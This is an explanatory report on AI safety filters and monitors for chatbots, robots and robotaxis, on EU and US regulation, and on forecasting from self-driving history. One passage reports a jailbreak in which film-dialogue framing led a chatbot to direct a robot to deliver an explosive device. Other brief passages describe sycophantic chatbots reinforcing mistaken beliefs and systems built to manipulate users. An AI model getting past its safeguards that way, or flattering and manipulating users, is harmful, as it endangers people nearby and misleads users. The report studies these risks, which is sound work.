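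Pandya and colleagues' monitor worked better because it was trained on later consequences. A rival monitor that learned only whether the next action would cause a crash warned too late for recovery, even when they paired it with a good fallback. Another version stopped the simulation when it detected danger. It had few crashes, but no more cars reached the goal than without a filter, and a real car can't stop instantly. Their own monitor was also seriously limited, recognising only 56 percent of the actions from which its fallback would fail to recover.

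In the shopping test, the agent had to bring a full cart below $50 by removing at most five items. The filter succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o, while the same small model without the training succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to establish much, but the test shows that the method doesn't depend on a moving vehicle. It does need a simulator that reports real consequences, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many uses of agents have none. Months of conversation with a distressed teenager, for example, are much harder to simulate than a shopping cart.

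### Who decides what counts as harm?

A crash is a failure for almost everyone, and so is an overspent budget once the user has set one. Conversations have less obvious limits. Bajcsy and Fisac describe four ways to set them:

- Society and designers can write rules that apply to everyone.
- A model can learn common sense, such as that people need to avoid electrocution.
- A user can state a personal need, such as avoiding a food that causes a severe allergic reaction.
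- A model can infer a need from someone's behaviour, such as a subject that brings back a past trauma.

The list is ordered from needs that people can debate and check in advance to needs that only a model has identified. A user can correct a stated allergy but may never learn that a chatbot has inferred a trauma, and so can't correct the inference if it's wrong. The sources can also conflict, as when someone asks a chatbot to keep a secret that a general rule would require it to report.

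Someone must then turn each need into a measurement. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a reply to a frustrated person must be empathetic. Software rates the person's frustration at 0.82 out of 1 and a proposed reply's empathy at 0.21. The rule requires an empathy score of at least 0.50, so the reply falls short by 0.29. A second component, the observer, rejects it and has the language model try again. A reply that scored 0.47 would pass if the designers tolerated a shortfall of 0.05, but not if they tolerated only 0.01.

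The calculation is similar to the car's, but the empathy score is only as good as the software that produces it, unlike a distance in metres, which doesn't depend on the designers' opinions. A model could learn phrases that score well without comforting anyone.

Ramnauth and colleagues have used such observers with robots that make small talk, robots that help autistic adults practise conversation at home, and a robot that calms upset children at a school. They found that language models told to make small talk gradually drifted back towards giving information and help, and that a written instruction alone could not prevent this. At home, the safest action was often to say nothing, because several people were already talking. The school robot sometimes had to interrupt a child who was stuck on one subject, which an ordinary politeness rule would forbid.

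These examples show that designers can build limits for particular places and people. Ramnauth and colleagues accept that the studies don't prove their approach works better than others. The robots also had narrow jobs, so their designers had a much better idea of what to prevent than developers of general chatbots do.

### How wrong can the model of the person be?

The proof behind the filter says nothing about a person who does something the designers ruled out. Suppose the limits cover 99 percent of the replies people actually give, and that each reply is independent of the others. In a conversation of 50 replies, the chance that at least one falls outside the limits is

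1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

So the guarantee would stop holding in about 39 percent of such conversations. Most of them would still end harmlessly, because an unexpected reply isn't necessarily dangerous. Designers could widen the limits to cover almost everything, but the filter would then block a lot of useful advice because someone might misuse it.

Pandya and colleagues tested how much the person matters by having their system advise a simulated driver, played by another LLM. They gave the system the correct steering choice each time, so it only had to phrase the choice in a way the driver would follow. Drives succeeded 84.9 percent of the time with an ordinary driver, but 53.3 percent of the time with a driver who listened only to advice that seemed urgent. The difference came from how the driver responded to the advice.

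When the system advised only in moments of danger, it cut the failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 percent for the ordinary driver but only from 67.8 to 57.1 percent for the other driver. Real people vary far more than two versions of one LLM, and they get tired of warnings. A robotaxi also has to predict people, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, but it can brake without persuading a driver to act.

In one drive, the adviser wrote its instruction to the reluctant driver in capital letters, which is reasonable when a car is about to hit something. But a system that predicts how people respond to its wording could also use those predictions against them, and Bajcsy and Fisac warn that malicious or reckless developers could build systems to manipulate their users. They think a filter would be harder to misuse this way because it considers everything a person might plausibly do, without predicting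 which response is most likely. An adviser that adjusts its tone to each listener loses some of that protection.

A filter also depends on what it can detect. Ramnauth and colleagues compare this to a robot's sensors, which limit any guarantee about the robot. In their example, someone tells a support chatbot that nobody would care if they disappeared. A reply that suggests rest could pass a check on tone and content. A filter that simulated the next few messages might detect that this reply often leads to a crisis, and switch to one that offers urgent help. They propose this lookahead but have not built it, and it would need a realistic model of a person in despair.

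### What fails to carry over from chatbots to robots

Filters for a robot's movements can offer stronger guarantees. According to *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), engineers can place a filter between an LLM and a machine to adjust the LLM's commands before anything moves. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes such a filter on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The filter calculates where the robot could be over several future steps and gives a formal guarantee that it will avoid obstacles, though this takes more computing than looking one step ahead.

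The guarantee gets weaker if the filter must learn to recognise danger from camera images. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports that filters trained only on a robot's safety manoeuvres misjudge the actions the robot would take in ordinary work, which are the ones the filter has to check.

Robot safety also involves more than avoiding obstacles and has at least three levels. Action safety is about how a robot moves, for example whether it pours without spilling. Decision safety is about whether it should pour at all. Human-centred safety is about the particular people nearby, including whether they can move away, what they expect and how they will react. A filter that enforces a speed limit helps with action safety but may not help with the other two.

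Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere argue that chatbot safeguards don't cover decisions about physical actions. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the engineer George Pappas explains that it is fine to pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The instruction could be the same in both cases, so a safeguard that looks for harmful requests would miss the danger, which comes from the robot's physical surroundings.

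Pappas contrasts this with chatbots, which developers have trained to refuse requests that are harmful almost anywhere, such as how to build a bomb. The contrast is too sharp, because chatbots need context too. A schedule for stopping a medicine is a reasonable request, but it can be deadly for someone with epilepsy. Chatbots often have less context than robots do, since they can't see the room. The difference is that a robot can act on its mistake before anyone reads it.

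Safeguards on what a model says can also fail to restrain what a robot does. Ma and colleagues list attacks in which a robot's language model gives a safe answer while the robot does something unsafe. In research that Penn Engineering cites, a chatbot given instructions written as film dialogue directed a robot to deliver an explosive device, despite the manufacturer's safeguards. Pappas and his colleagues recommend explicit rules for the model, checks at several stages of the system, and training data that includes safety information.

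Even without an attacker, a sensible plan can fail in the physical world. Ma and colleagues report that robot arms have used too much force after misinterpreting instructions such as "move quickly". They give four reasons why robots are hard to secure:

- A plan can make sense in words and still ignore friction, force or timing.
- The same action can be safe or dangerous depending on small differences, such as how the robot is gripping an object.
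- Small errors can grow as they pass from perception to decision to action and round again.
- Steps that are each safe can add up to something unsafe.

The third reason needs a qualification, because engineers use feedback to make errors smaller. In the simplest case, each pass of the loop multiplies the error by a number *k*. After 20 passes, an error shrinks to 12 percent of its original size if *k* is 0.9, but grows to nearly seven times its original size if *k* is 1.1. The value of *k* is below 1 when a car detects that it has drifted left and steers back, but it may be above 1 when a robot misjudges where a cup is, knocks it and then reaches for the cup's old position.

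Ma and colleagues blame part of the problem on how the layers communicate. Perception software's estimate of where the cup is may be uncertain, but the software rarely passes that uncertainty on, so the robot moves at full speed when it should slow down or look again. The Cruise robotaxi that braked in front of a Prius also acted on an uncertain prediction, but in that case slowing down was part of the failure.

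A conversation can also have a *k* above 1. If a user mentions a mistaken belief and a flattering chatbot agrees, the user may state it more firmly, which then gives the chatbot a stronger claim to agree with. The fourth reason also applies to long conversations, such as the one the Raine family describes.

### Is "generative" against "control" still the right division?

"Generative" describes how a system produces its output, while "control" describes what the output is for. A robot foundation model is generative and is used for control, so the two words no longer name separate groups. They still help predict some risks. A system that generates language can invent a source, whatever else it does, and a system that moves something heavy needs time to stop it.

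Asking whether a system is in a loop gets closer to what matters for safety, but the question is too broad by itself, because a thermostat and a homework chatbot are both in loops. Their loops differ in who acts on the output, what the system can measure afterwards and what it can do when something goes wrong.

| System | Who or what carries out the output | What the system can measure afterwards | Fallback |
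|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | The reader, if they choose to | What the reader types next | Ask a question, refuse or suggest other help |
| AI adviser to a driver | The driver | The car's movement | Give a clearer or more urgent warning |
| Software agent | Other software, usually at once | The new page, file or error message | Pause, or undo the action if possible |
| Robot with a foundation model | Motors | New camera images | Slow down or stop, unless that drops something |
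| Robotaxi | Brakes and steering | The road, through several kinds of sensor | Stop, unless that blocks or endangers others |

By these criteria, a software agent is closer to a robotaxi than to a chatbot, because its output takes effect without a reader first deciding to act on it. Unlike a moving car, though, it can wait for approval.

A company can also move a system from one row to another without retraining it. If it connects a chatbot to a user's bank account, for example, a wrong answer can cause a wrong payment. The company's earlier tests would still show how often the model makes mistakes on the test questions, but not how many mistakes the user used to catch or whether anything now catches them before the money leaves the account.

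## Which laws treat them as one thing, and which separate them?

Connecting a chatbot to a customer's bank account or a robot arm may change which safety laws apply. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers chatbots and robotaxis under a single definition but sets very different duties for each. The United States has no such general law. Its federal government regulates a robotaxi as a car, and several states have separate laws for the largest AI models.

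### The EU's definition of AI

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition in Article 3(1) of the Act into seven elements. An AI system:

1. runs on a machine;
2. works with some independence from people;
3. may adapt after release;
4. has objectives, whether or not anyone has stated them;
5. infers from its input how to generate outputs;
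6. produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions;
7. can influence a physical or virtual environment through those outputs.

The word "may" makes the third element, adaptation after release, optional, so a chatbot whose weights stay fixed still counts. The fifth element, inference, does most to separate AI from other software. A system can infer because it learned from data or because it reasons from knowledge that experts have encoded. A thermostat that follows an engineer's fixed rule does not infer in either way.

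Chatbots and robotaxis both fit the definition easily. The Commission gives self-driving cars as an example of systems that make predictions and text generators as an example of systems that produce content. It adds that content is technically a series of predictions or decisions, which fairly describes how an LLM produces tokens.

Simpler software is harder to classify. The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and issued the final text that July. They exclude four kinds of system:

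- *Basic data processing*, such as a spreadsheet or a chart of last month's sales.
- *Classical heuristics*, such as a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by a fixed formula.
- *Some optimisation*, such as a learned model that only speeds up an established weather simulation.
- *Simple prediction*, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

The guidelines exclude the chess program but count early medical expert systems as AI, which is odd because both followed rules that people had written. The guidelines could be read as including or excluding A*, Shakey's route-finding method, because it is a search method, which they include, but relies on a heuristic, which they exclude.

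The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objects in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the Commission has made the boundary less clear. Its main example is logistic regression, a long-established method that learns a weight for each fact about a person, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. The guidelines list it among the methods outside the definition, but they do so in a passage about software that speeds up calculations, and ICCL argues that the exclusion applies only to such software. On that reading, a welfare office that used logistic regression to decide who receives benefits would be using an AI system.

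ICCL also calls two of the Commission's reasons strange: that a method may be basic data processing if people have used it for many years, and that a system falls outside the definition if a basic statistical rule could perform as well. Taken literally, the second test would exempt a large neural network that predicts no better than an average. ICCL's argument is stronger, since neither a method's age nor its poor accuracy makes a wrong decision less harmful.

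The dispute matters more to banks and welfare offices than to the makers of chatbots and robotaxis, because those products count as AI on any reading of the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The Commission expects the vast majority of systems that meet the definition to face no duties under the Act.

### How the Act divides what it has defined

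The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains. For systems, the heaviest duties fall on providers of those classed as "high-risk", who must manage risks, check training data, keep logs, arrange human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust.

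National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU product laws listed in the Act, and that an independent body must assess before sale. The second covers uses in eight areas, including employment, education and access to essential services. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for these uses and on 2 August 2028 for products.

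The second route depends on a system's intended purpose. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system cannot be high-risk by this route unless its provider intends it for one of the listed uses, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. A general chatbot can therefore stay outside the high-risk class even if millions of people ask it about their medicines. This makes statements like OpenAI's that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care matter more.

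For products, classification depends less on the provider's description. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that a component is a safety component if its provider intends it to protect people, or if its failure would endanger them. Lane assistance in a car qualifies, and so does software that only improves a gas heater's efficiency, because a fault in the software could produce carbon monoxide.

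Annex I of the Act splits the product laws into two sections. Section A includes the laws on medical devices, toys and lifts, and AI in those products has to meet the high-risk duties directly. Section B includes the laws on cars, aircraft and trains. Article 2(2) exempts AI in these products from most of the Act, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The provisions that still apply mainly classify the system, allow tests in real conditions and amend the sector laws.

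The amendments for cars and aircraft are fairly weak. When the Commission writes new rules under those laws, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account", but it has no deadline for writing any. A robotaxi's driving software can therefore be a high-risk AI system even though almost none of the AI Act's duties apply to it directly. ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology, lists 2 August 2028 as the date when high-risk obligations take effect for vehicle safety components. But under Article 2(2), carmakers will have such obligations only if vehicle law contains them.

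### Why machinery moved

Industrial robots were in Section A alongside medical devices until 27 July 2026, when Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to Section B. According to its official text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers made the change because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap, and they wanted simpler rules that suited the specific nature of machinery.

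The high-risk requirements are supposed to move as well. The Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation, and the new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. They must "reflect" the AI Act's requirements and give a consistent level of protection, which is a stronger instruction than the one for cars. The Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must still assess risks against the current state of technology while standards are missing.

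The European Trade Union Confederation opposed the move in Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*. It imagines a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The confederation warns of two years of uncertainty before the Commission's new rules apply, and argues that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

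The limbo is less serious than it sounds, because the AI Act's own duties for products do not start until 2 August 2028 either, after the omnibus postponed them by a year for every product in Section A. The move itself reduces workers' protection only if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker rules. Still, the move is a real change, because the duties would otherwise have applied to robots in August 2028 without any further decision. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, complains that the safeguards are therefore no longer automatic.

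The federation also notes that lawmakers had already cut the categories of machinery that need independent assessment from 25 to six. A product that needs no such assessment cannot be high-risk under the AI Act. Two of the remaining six categories cover safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour, but it is less clear whether a robot whose model stays fixed after training belongs in those two categories.

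Lawmakers made the change on little evidence. The Commission's original proposal amended only the AI Act and the aviation law, and Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical. Negotiators added the move of machinery later. The European Parliament had wanted to move every product in Section A, but only machinery moved. BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) welcomed the decision to leave medical devices and toys in Section A.

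### Rules for the model itself

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and give information to the companies that build on them. If training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

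The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The 2026 amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising a system, such as ChatGPT, whose provider built the underlying model. But the amendment makes an exception for the products in Annex I, so if OpenAI sold a factory robot that ran on its own model, a national authority would supervise the robot.

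A few rules apply only to generative AI. Developers must mark synthetic text, images and sound so that software can detect them. For systems already on the market before August, the deadline is 2 December 2026. From the same day, the Act bans any system that makes intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is the system's purpose or its developer has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

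### Cars and models in the United States

NHTSA sets federal standards for car parts such as brakes and air bags. Manufacturers certify their own cars and do not need the agency's approval before selling them, whereas a carmaker in the EU needs approval for each type of vehicle. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall if a defect, whether in a brake hose or a neural network, makes a car unreasonably dangerous.

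States decide who may drive on their roads. In California, a robotaxi company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to operate without a driver and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. California could therefore take Cruise's cars off the road after the crash of October 2023 without changing any law on AI.

The states have regulated generative models ahead of the federal government. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and developers must report certain safety incidents to the state. Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulate developers of large models.

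California's SB 53 and federal vehicle law both concern safety, but they apply to harms of very different sizes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Like the developers' own thresholds, this definition excludes a single death after bad medical advice. Federal vehicle law requires a robotaxi company to report a crash that sends one person to hospital.

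States have begun to address smaller harms with laws on particular uses. California's SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The law covers chatbots based on what they do for people, regardless of how much computing power their developers used.

Federal law also limits states more on vehicles than on AI models. Congress has barred states from setting their own performance standards for anything that a federal vehicle standard covers. By October 2026, it had passed no such law for AI models. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws.

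### A liability law that ignores the label

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 treats software of any kind as a product, including a tax program, a chatbot and the driving software in a car. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date.

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. This could help people who sue over a neural network, because its outputs are hard to explain.

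The directive separates software from information. It does not count the content of a digital file, such as the text of an e-book, as a product. The Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the previous directive in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on sore skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

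A robotaxi that brakes too late clearly has a product defect if its software is to blame. A chatbot that produces a dangerous dosing schedule is a harder case. Its developer could compare the schedule to advice printed in a newspaper. The user could reply that a newspaper prints what a person wrote, while the chatbot's software composed the schedule, so the error is a fault in how the product works. The user's argument seems stronger, but a court will have to decide.

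American courts face the same question under state law. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a companion chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed, but only to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas and expressions in its conversations.

### One model in three products

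Suppose a company trains a large generative model and sells it in the EU as a chatbot. A second company uses the model to guide a robot arm that works beside people, and a third uses it to plan a car's path. The developer has the same duties for the model in all three cases, but the products fall under different laws.

| | Chatbot | Factory robot | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main EU safety law | AI Act | Machinery Regulation | Vehicle approval law |
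| High-risk AI duties | None, unless the company intends a listed use or sells it as a medical device | Through the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028 | Only once vehicle law includes them, with no deadline |
| Independent check before sale | None | For some learned safety functions | Approval of each vehicle type |
| Supervisor | AI Office | National authority for machinery | National vehicle authority |
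| Liability for defects | Directive 2024/2853 | Directive 2024/2853 | Directive 2024/2853 |
| Main US rules | State laws on large models and companion chatbots | Workplace safety law, with no federal approval before sale | Federal vehicle standards and state permits |

The vehicle approval law consists mainly of Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144. *EU AI Act* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists both among the sector laws connected to the Act.

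If the company sold its chatbot for diagnosing illness, the chatbot would become a medical device. It would then probably need an independent assessment and, from August 2028, have to meet the high-risk duties directly, even though the model would be the same.

Suppose the developer releases an update that makes the model worse at judging distances in images. The makers of the robot and the car would both need to know. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the supplier of a model to agree in writing to give the maker of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs. But that article does not apply to products in Section B, so the carmaker never had this right, and the robot maker lost the prospect of it in July 2026. Article 25 is also missing from the list of requirements that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation. Both companies can still rely on the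 documentation that every developer of a general-purpose model must provide, and on whatever their contracts say.

### One law for all AI, or one for each industry?

Supporters of a single law argue that it leaves fewer gaps. TÜV AI.Lab, which belongs to the certification industry, found that 11 of the 12 sector laws then in Section A contained no requirements specific to AI. An industry association warned that moving the products covered by those laws out of the Act would leave a gap of five to ten years. DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), which reports both claims, replies that the finding describes the laws before any move, and that the Commission can add requirements quickly through secondary legislation. The two-year deadline for machinery will test that reply. Both sides have money at stake, because certifiers earn fees from assessments and DIGITALEUROPE represents companies that would pay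 them.

The argument that sector laws leave gaps is strongest for general chatbots. Without an AI law, vehicle law would still cover cars, but no sector law would cover general chatbots.

One argument for sector laws is that their regulators already have expertise that a general AI regulator would have to learn. People who approve cars, for example, know how to test brakes and what human drivers do on the same roads. A general AI law can also define terms differently from sector laws. DIGITALEUROPE points out that "safety component" has slightly different meanings in the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, and that "risk" differs between the Act and medical device law. Engineers who have to satisfy two definitions may spend time on paperwork that doesn't improve safety.

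The complaint about double approval is weaker. DIGITALEUROPE says the maker of an industrial robot had to undergo two separate assessments that could not legally be merged, but later in the same document it acknowledges that Article 43(3) made the AI Act's requirements part of the sector's own assessment. Its other objections are more convincing: the requirements still overlap, standards are late, and too few assessors are qualified. Only about 20 of the 44 bodies that assess medical devices planned to apply for approval under the AI Act.

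The size of the burden is also uncertain. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) claims that the move saves a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in its first year. Niestadt reports that the Commission originally estimated that a company would spend at most €10,000 on the Act, though it has since accepted that several costs could be higher. The two figures may not cover the same work, but a sixtyfold difference suggests that nobody knew the cost well. Before the deal, industriAll Europe had reasonably asked whether any evidence showed that Section A burdened machinery disproportionately.

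Lawmakers chose a less drastic remedy for the products that stayed in Section A. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must identify where a sector law already gives equal protection, and can then remove the matching duty in the AI Act. Assessors will be able to apply once for approval under both laws. This approach, which could have worked for machinery too, avoids much of the duplication and keeps the AI Act's duties wherever the sector law has none.

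Neither kind of law alone is enough for a product like the robot arm. A machinery inspector may know how much force is safe near a worker's hand but not how to test a generative model, and an AI specialist may have the opposite problem. The 2026 amendment addresses this with a new annex on assessors' qualifications, which has one set of codes for products and another for technologies. The technology codes have separate entries for older rule-based AI, most machine learning, generative AI, and emerging kinds such as agents. Authorities can combine the two sets, so they could require the assessor of a medical chatbot to be competent in both medical devices and generative models.

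## What can self-driving cars tell forecasters about other AI?

Lawmakers who set deadlines for 2027 and 2028 have to guess what AI will be able to do by then and how many people will use it. Forecasters often look to self-driving cars because engineers have worked on them for about 40 years and much of the record is public.

In *reference-class forecasting*, forecasters predict one case by finding out what happened in similar cases, known as the reference class, and starting from the typical result. Someone planning a tunnel, for example, would check how late earlier tunnels finished before considering what is special about theirs.

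A forecast can depend on which class of technology the forecaster uses for comparison. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how soon most people will let a software agent pay their bills without approval. If they compare the agent with self-driving vehicles, the answer is decades. A truck at Carnegie Mellon University drove itself in 1986, and 40 years later Waymo operates in only 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). If they compare it with chatbots, the answer could be two years, since about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product. The agent is like a car because its mistakes take effect at once, but like a chatbot because another copy costs little. As with Kim's jade, the forecaster needs to know which of these similarities determines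 how soon people will let the agent pay their bills.

### How METR compared driving with software

In July 2025, METR published a comparison of how fast AI was improving in different fields, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*. It used the 50 percent time horizon, the measure it later applied to GPT-5.6 Sol. If a task takes a skilled person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, then in its simplest form

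*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(*β* log₂(*t*/*h*)))

The number *β* measures how much harder longer tasks are for the model. METR's typical value is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 77 percent of 15-minute tasks and 35 percent of two-hour tasks.

For the comparison, METR used nine existing benchmarks instead of running new tests, and estimated how long their tasks take people. Where a benchmark had separate scores for easy and hard tasks, METR could estimate both *h* and *β*. Where only an overall score existed, it assumed *β* was 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave results within a factor of two of the full method, and usually within 25 percent.

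METR needed a different method for Tesla's driver-assistance system because ordinary driving isn't divided into scored tasks. It used data from a website where drivers report how far they travel between disengagements, the moments when the software stops driving and the person takes over. It converted miles into hours by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. If failures occur at a constant rate, the 50 percent horizon is ln 2, or about 0.69, times the average time between them, by the same formula that underlies the rule of three. For example, a car that averaged 200 miles between disengagements, half in cities and half on highways, would average five hours between them, so its 50 percent horizon would be about three and a half hours.

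| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and maths contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving with Tesla's system | Roughly similar to software, in a preliminary version | About 20 months |

The preliminary version, *Cross-domain time horizon*, suggests that driving differed from software mainly in how fast its time horizon grew. The horizon of Tesla's system doubled about 0.6 times a year, which would multiply it by eight in five years. A horizon that doubled every four months would grow about 33,000-fold in the same period. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

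### How much weight can the driving figure bear?

METR warns that any single benchmark result is noisy. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are simple to run and score, which makes them easier to train for than real work. The driving data came from real roads, so part of the gap between driving and software may come from comparing real-world performance with test results.

Tesla's drivers may also have used the system only where they expected it to work, and some disengagements would not have led to a crash. Most importantly, METR measured driver assistance, not a robotaxi. It thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data METR would need. The figure of 0.6 doublings a year therefore applies to one company's product, not to self-driving in general.

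A 50 percent horizon is also a poor guide to when a product is ready, because nobody would use a robotaxi that completed only half its trips. In the example above, the car that averages five hours between disengagements has a 99 percent horizon of only three minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon for software because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short. METR expects a similar trend at high reliability, but it is inferring this from its 50 and 80 percent results.

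METR has updated its software figures since 2025, but its log to May 2026 lists no update to its driving figure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) again found a doubling time of about seven months for software over the whole period since 2019. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### How fast have driverless services grown?

Waymo's ridership grew much faster than Tesla's reliability. Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). That is one doubling every six or seven months, about the same as METR's long-run figure for software. The two rates measure different things, but a forecaster who looked only at rides would not think self-driving had progressed slowly.

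Growth may have slowed since. Waymo said in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. At the earlier pace it would have reached a million by November, but that month a spokesperson still put the figure at only "over half a million". FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026*, which appears to be an automated forecast, estimates the true number at 550,000 to 700,000. It also reports that weekly driverless miles rose by about 50 percent between the second quarter and late November, to 6 million.

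Like Waymo, the Chinese company Baidu runs a large robotaxi service, called Apollo Go. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Apollo Go covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter of 2026. By October it was operating or testing in 30 cities.

### The argument that costly errors slow AI down

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving as evidence that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They distinguish between inventing methods, building products with them, and using those products. Methods can improve rapidly without a rapid change in use.

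Their argument about cars runs as follows:

1. A driving system improves through a cycle in which better software can drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data, which improves the software.
2. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar cycle in hours, because losing a practice game hurt nobody.
3. A car company can't expand each round of driving much beyond the last until it has reason to think the cars are safe.
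4. The cycle therefore took more than two decades, and other AI products whose errors are costly should face similar delays.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give the example of a tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already recognised the sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor think hidden errors of this kind are a major reason organisations still use decades-old statistical methods to make many important decisions about people.

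Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave a more detailed account of the delay in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Around 2014, he took a ride in a Waymo car that seemed perfect, and he thought the product was close. He describes the work as a "march of nines". A demonstration that succeeds 90 percent of the time has one nine, and each further nine, to 99 percent and then 99.9 percent, takes the same amount of work.

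Karpathy recalled, without being sure, that Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there. Each further nine means ten times as long between failures, which takes 3.3 doublings. METR's figure for Tesla implies a slower pace, about five and a half years per nine. Koopman said 99 percent accuracy is six nines short of what life-critical uses require. Gaining six nines would take 10 to 15 years at the pace Karpathy remembers and 33 years at METR's. These estimates are too rough to predict when any product will be ready, but both are long compared with the few months between new language models.

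Karpathy thinks some software needs the same care, because a single mistake in important code could expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel added that a coding agent would produce seven years of a person's output in much less time. An agent with the same error rate as a person could therefore cause serious failures far more often.

### Why other AI may not follow the same path

Much AI work doesn't need extremely high reliability. Karpathy accepts that people can write casual software with AI and tolerate its mistakes. The landlord who uses a chatbot to write polite emails can read each one before sending it. For tasks like these, the history of self-driving gives little reason to expect a delay.

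Copying software is also much cheaper than building cars. Patel made this point in the interview, and Karpathy agreed that anything made only of "bits" can change far faster than something in the physical world. Obstacles other than safety have also slowed robotaxis. Sriram reports in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* that Lyft's finance chief, Michael Brous, expects them to take "a long time" to scale because of hardware, regulation, operations and a backlash against AI. A language model needs no depot or charging station for each new user. If physical costs like these explain much of the delay, fewer of its causes apply to other AI.

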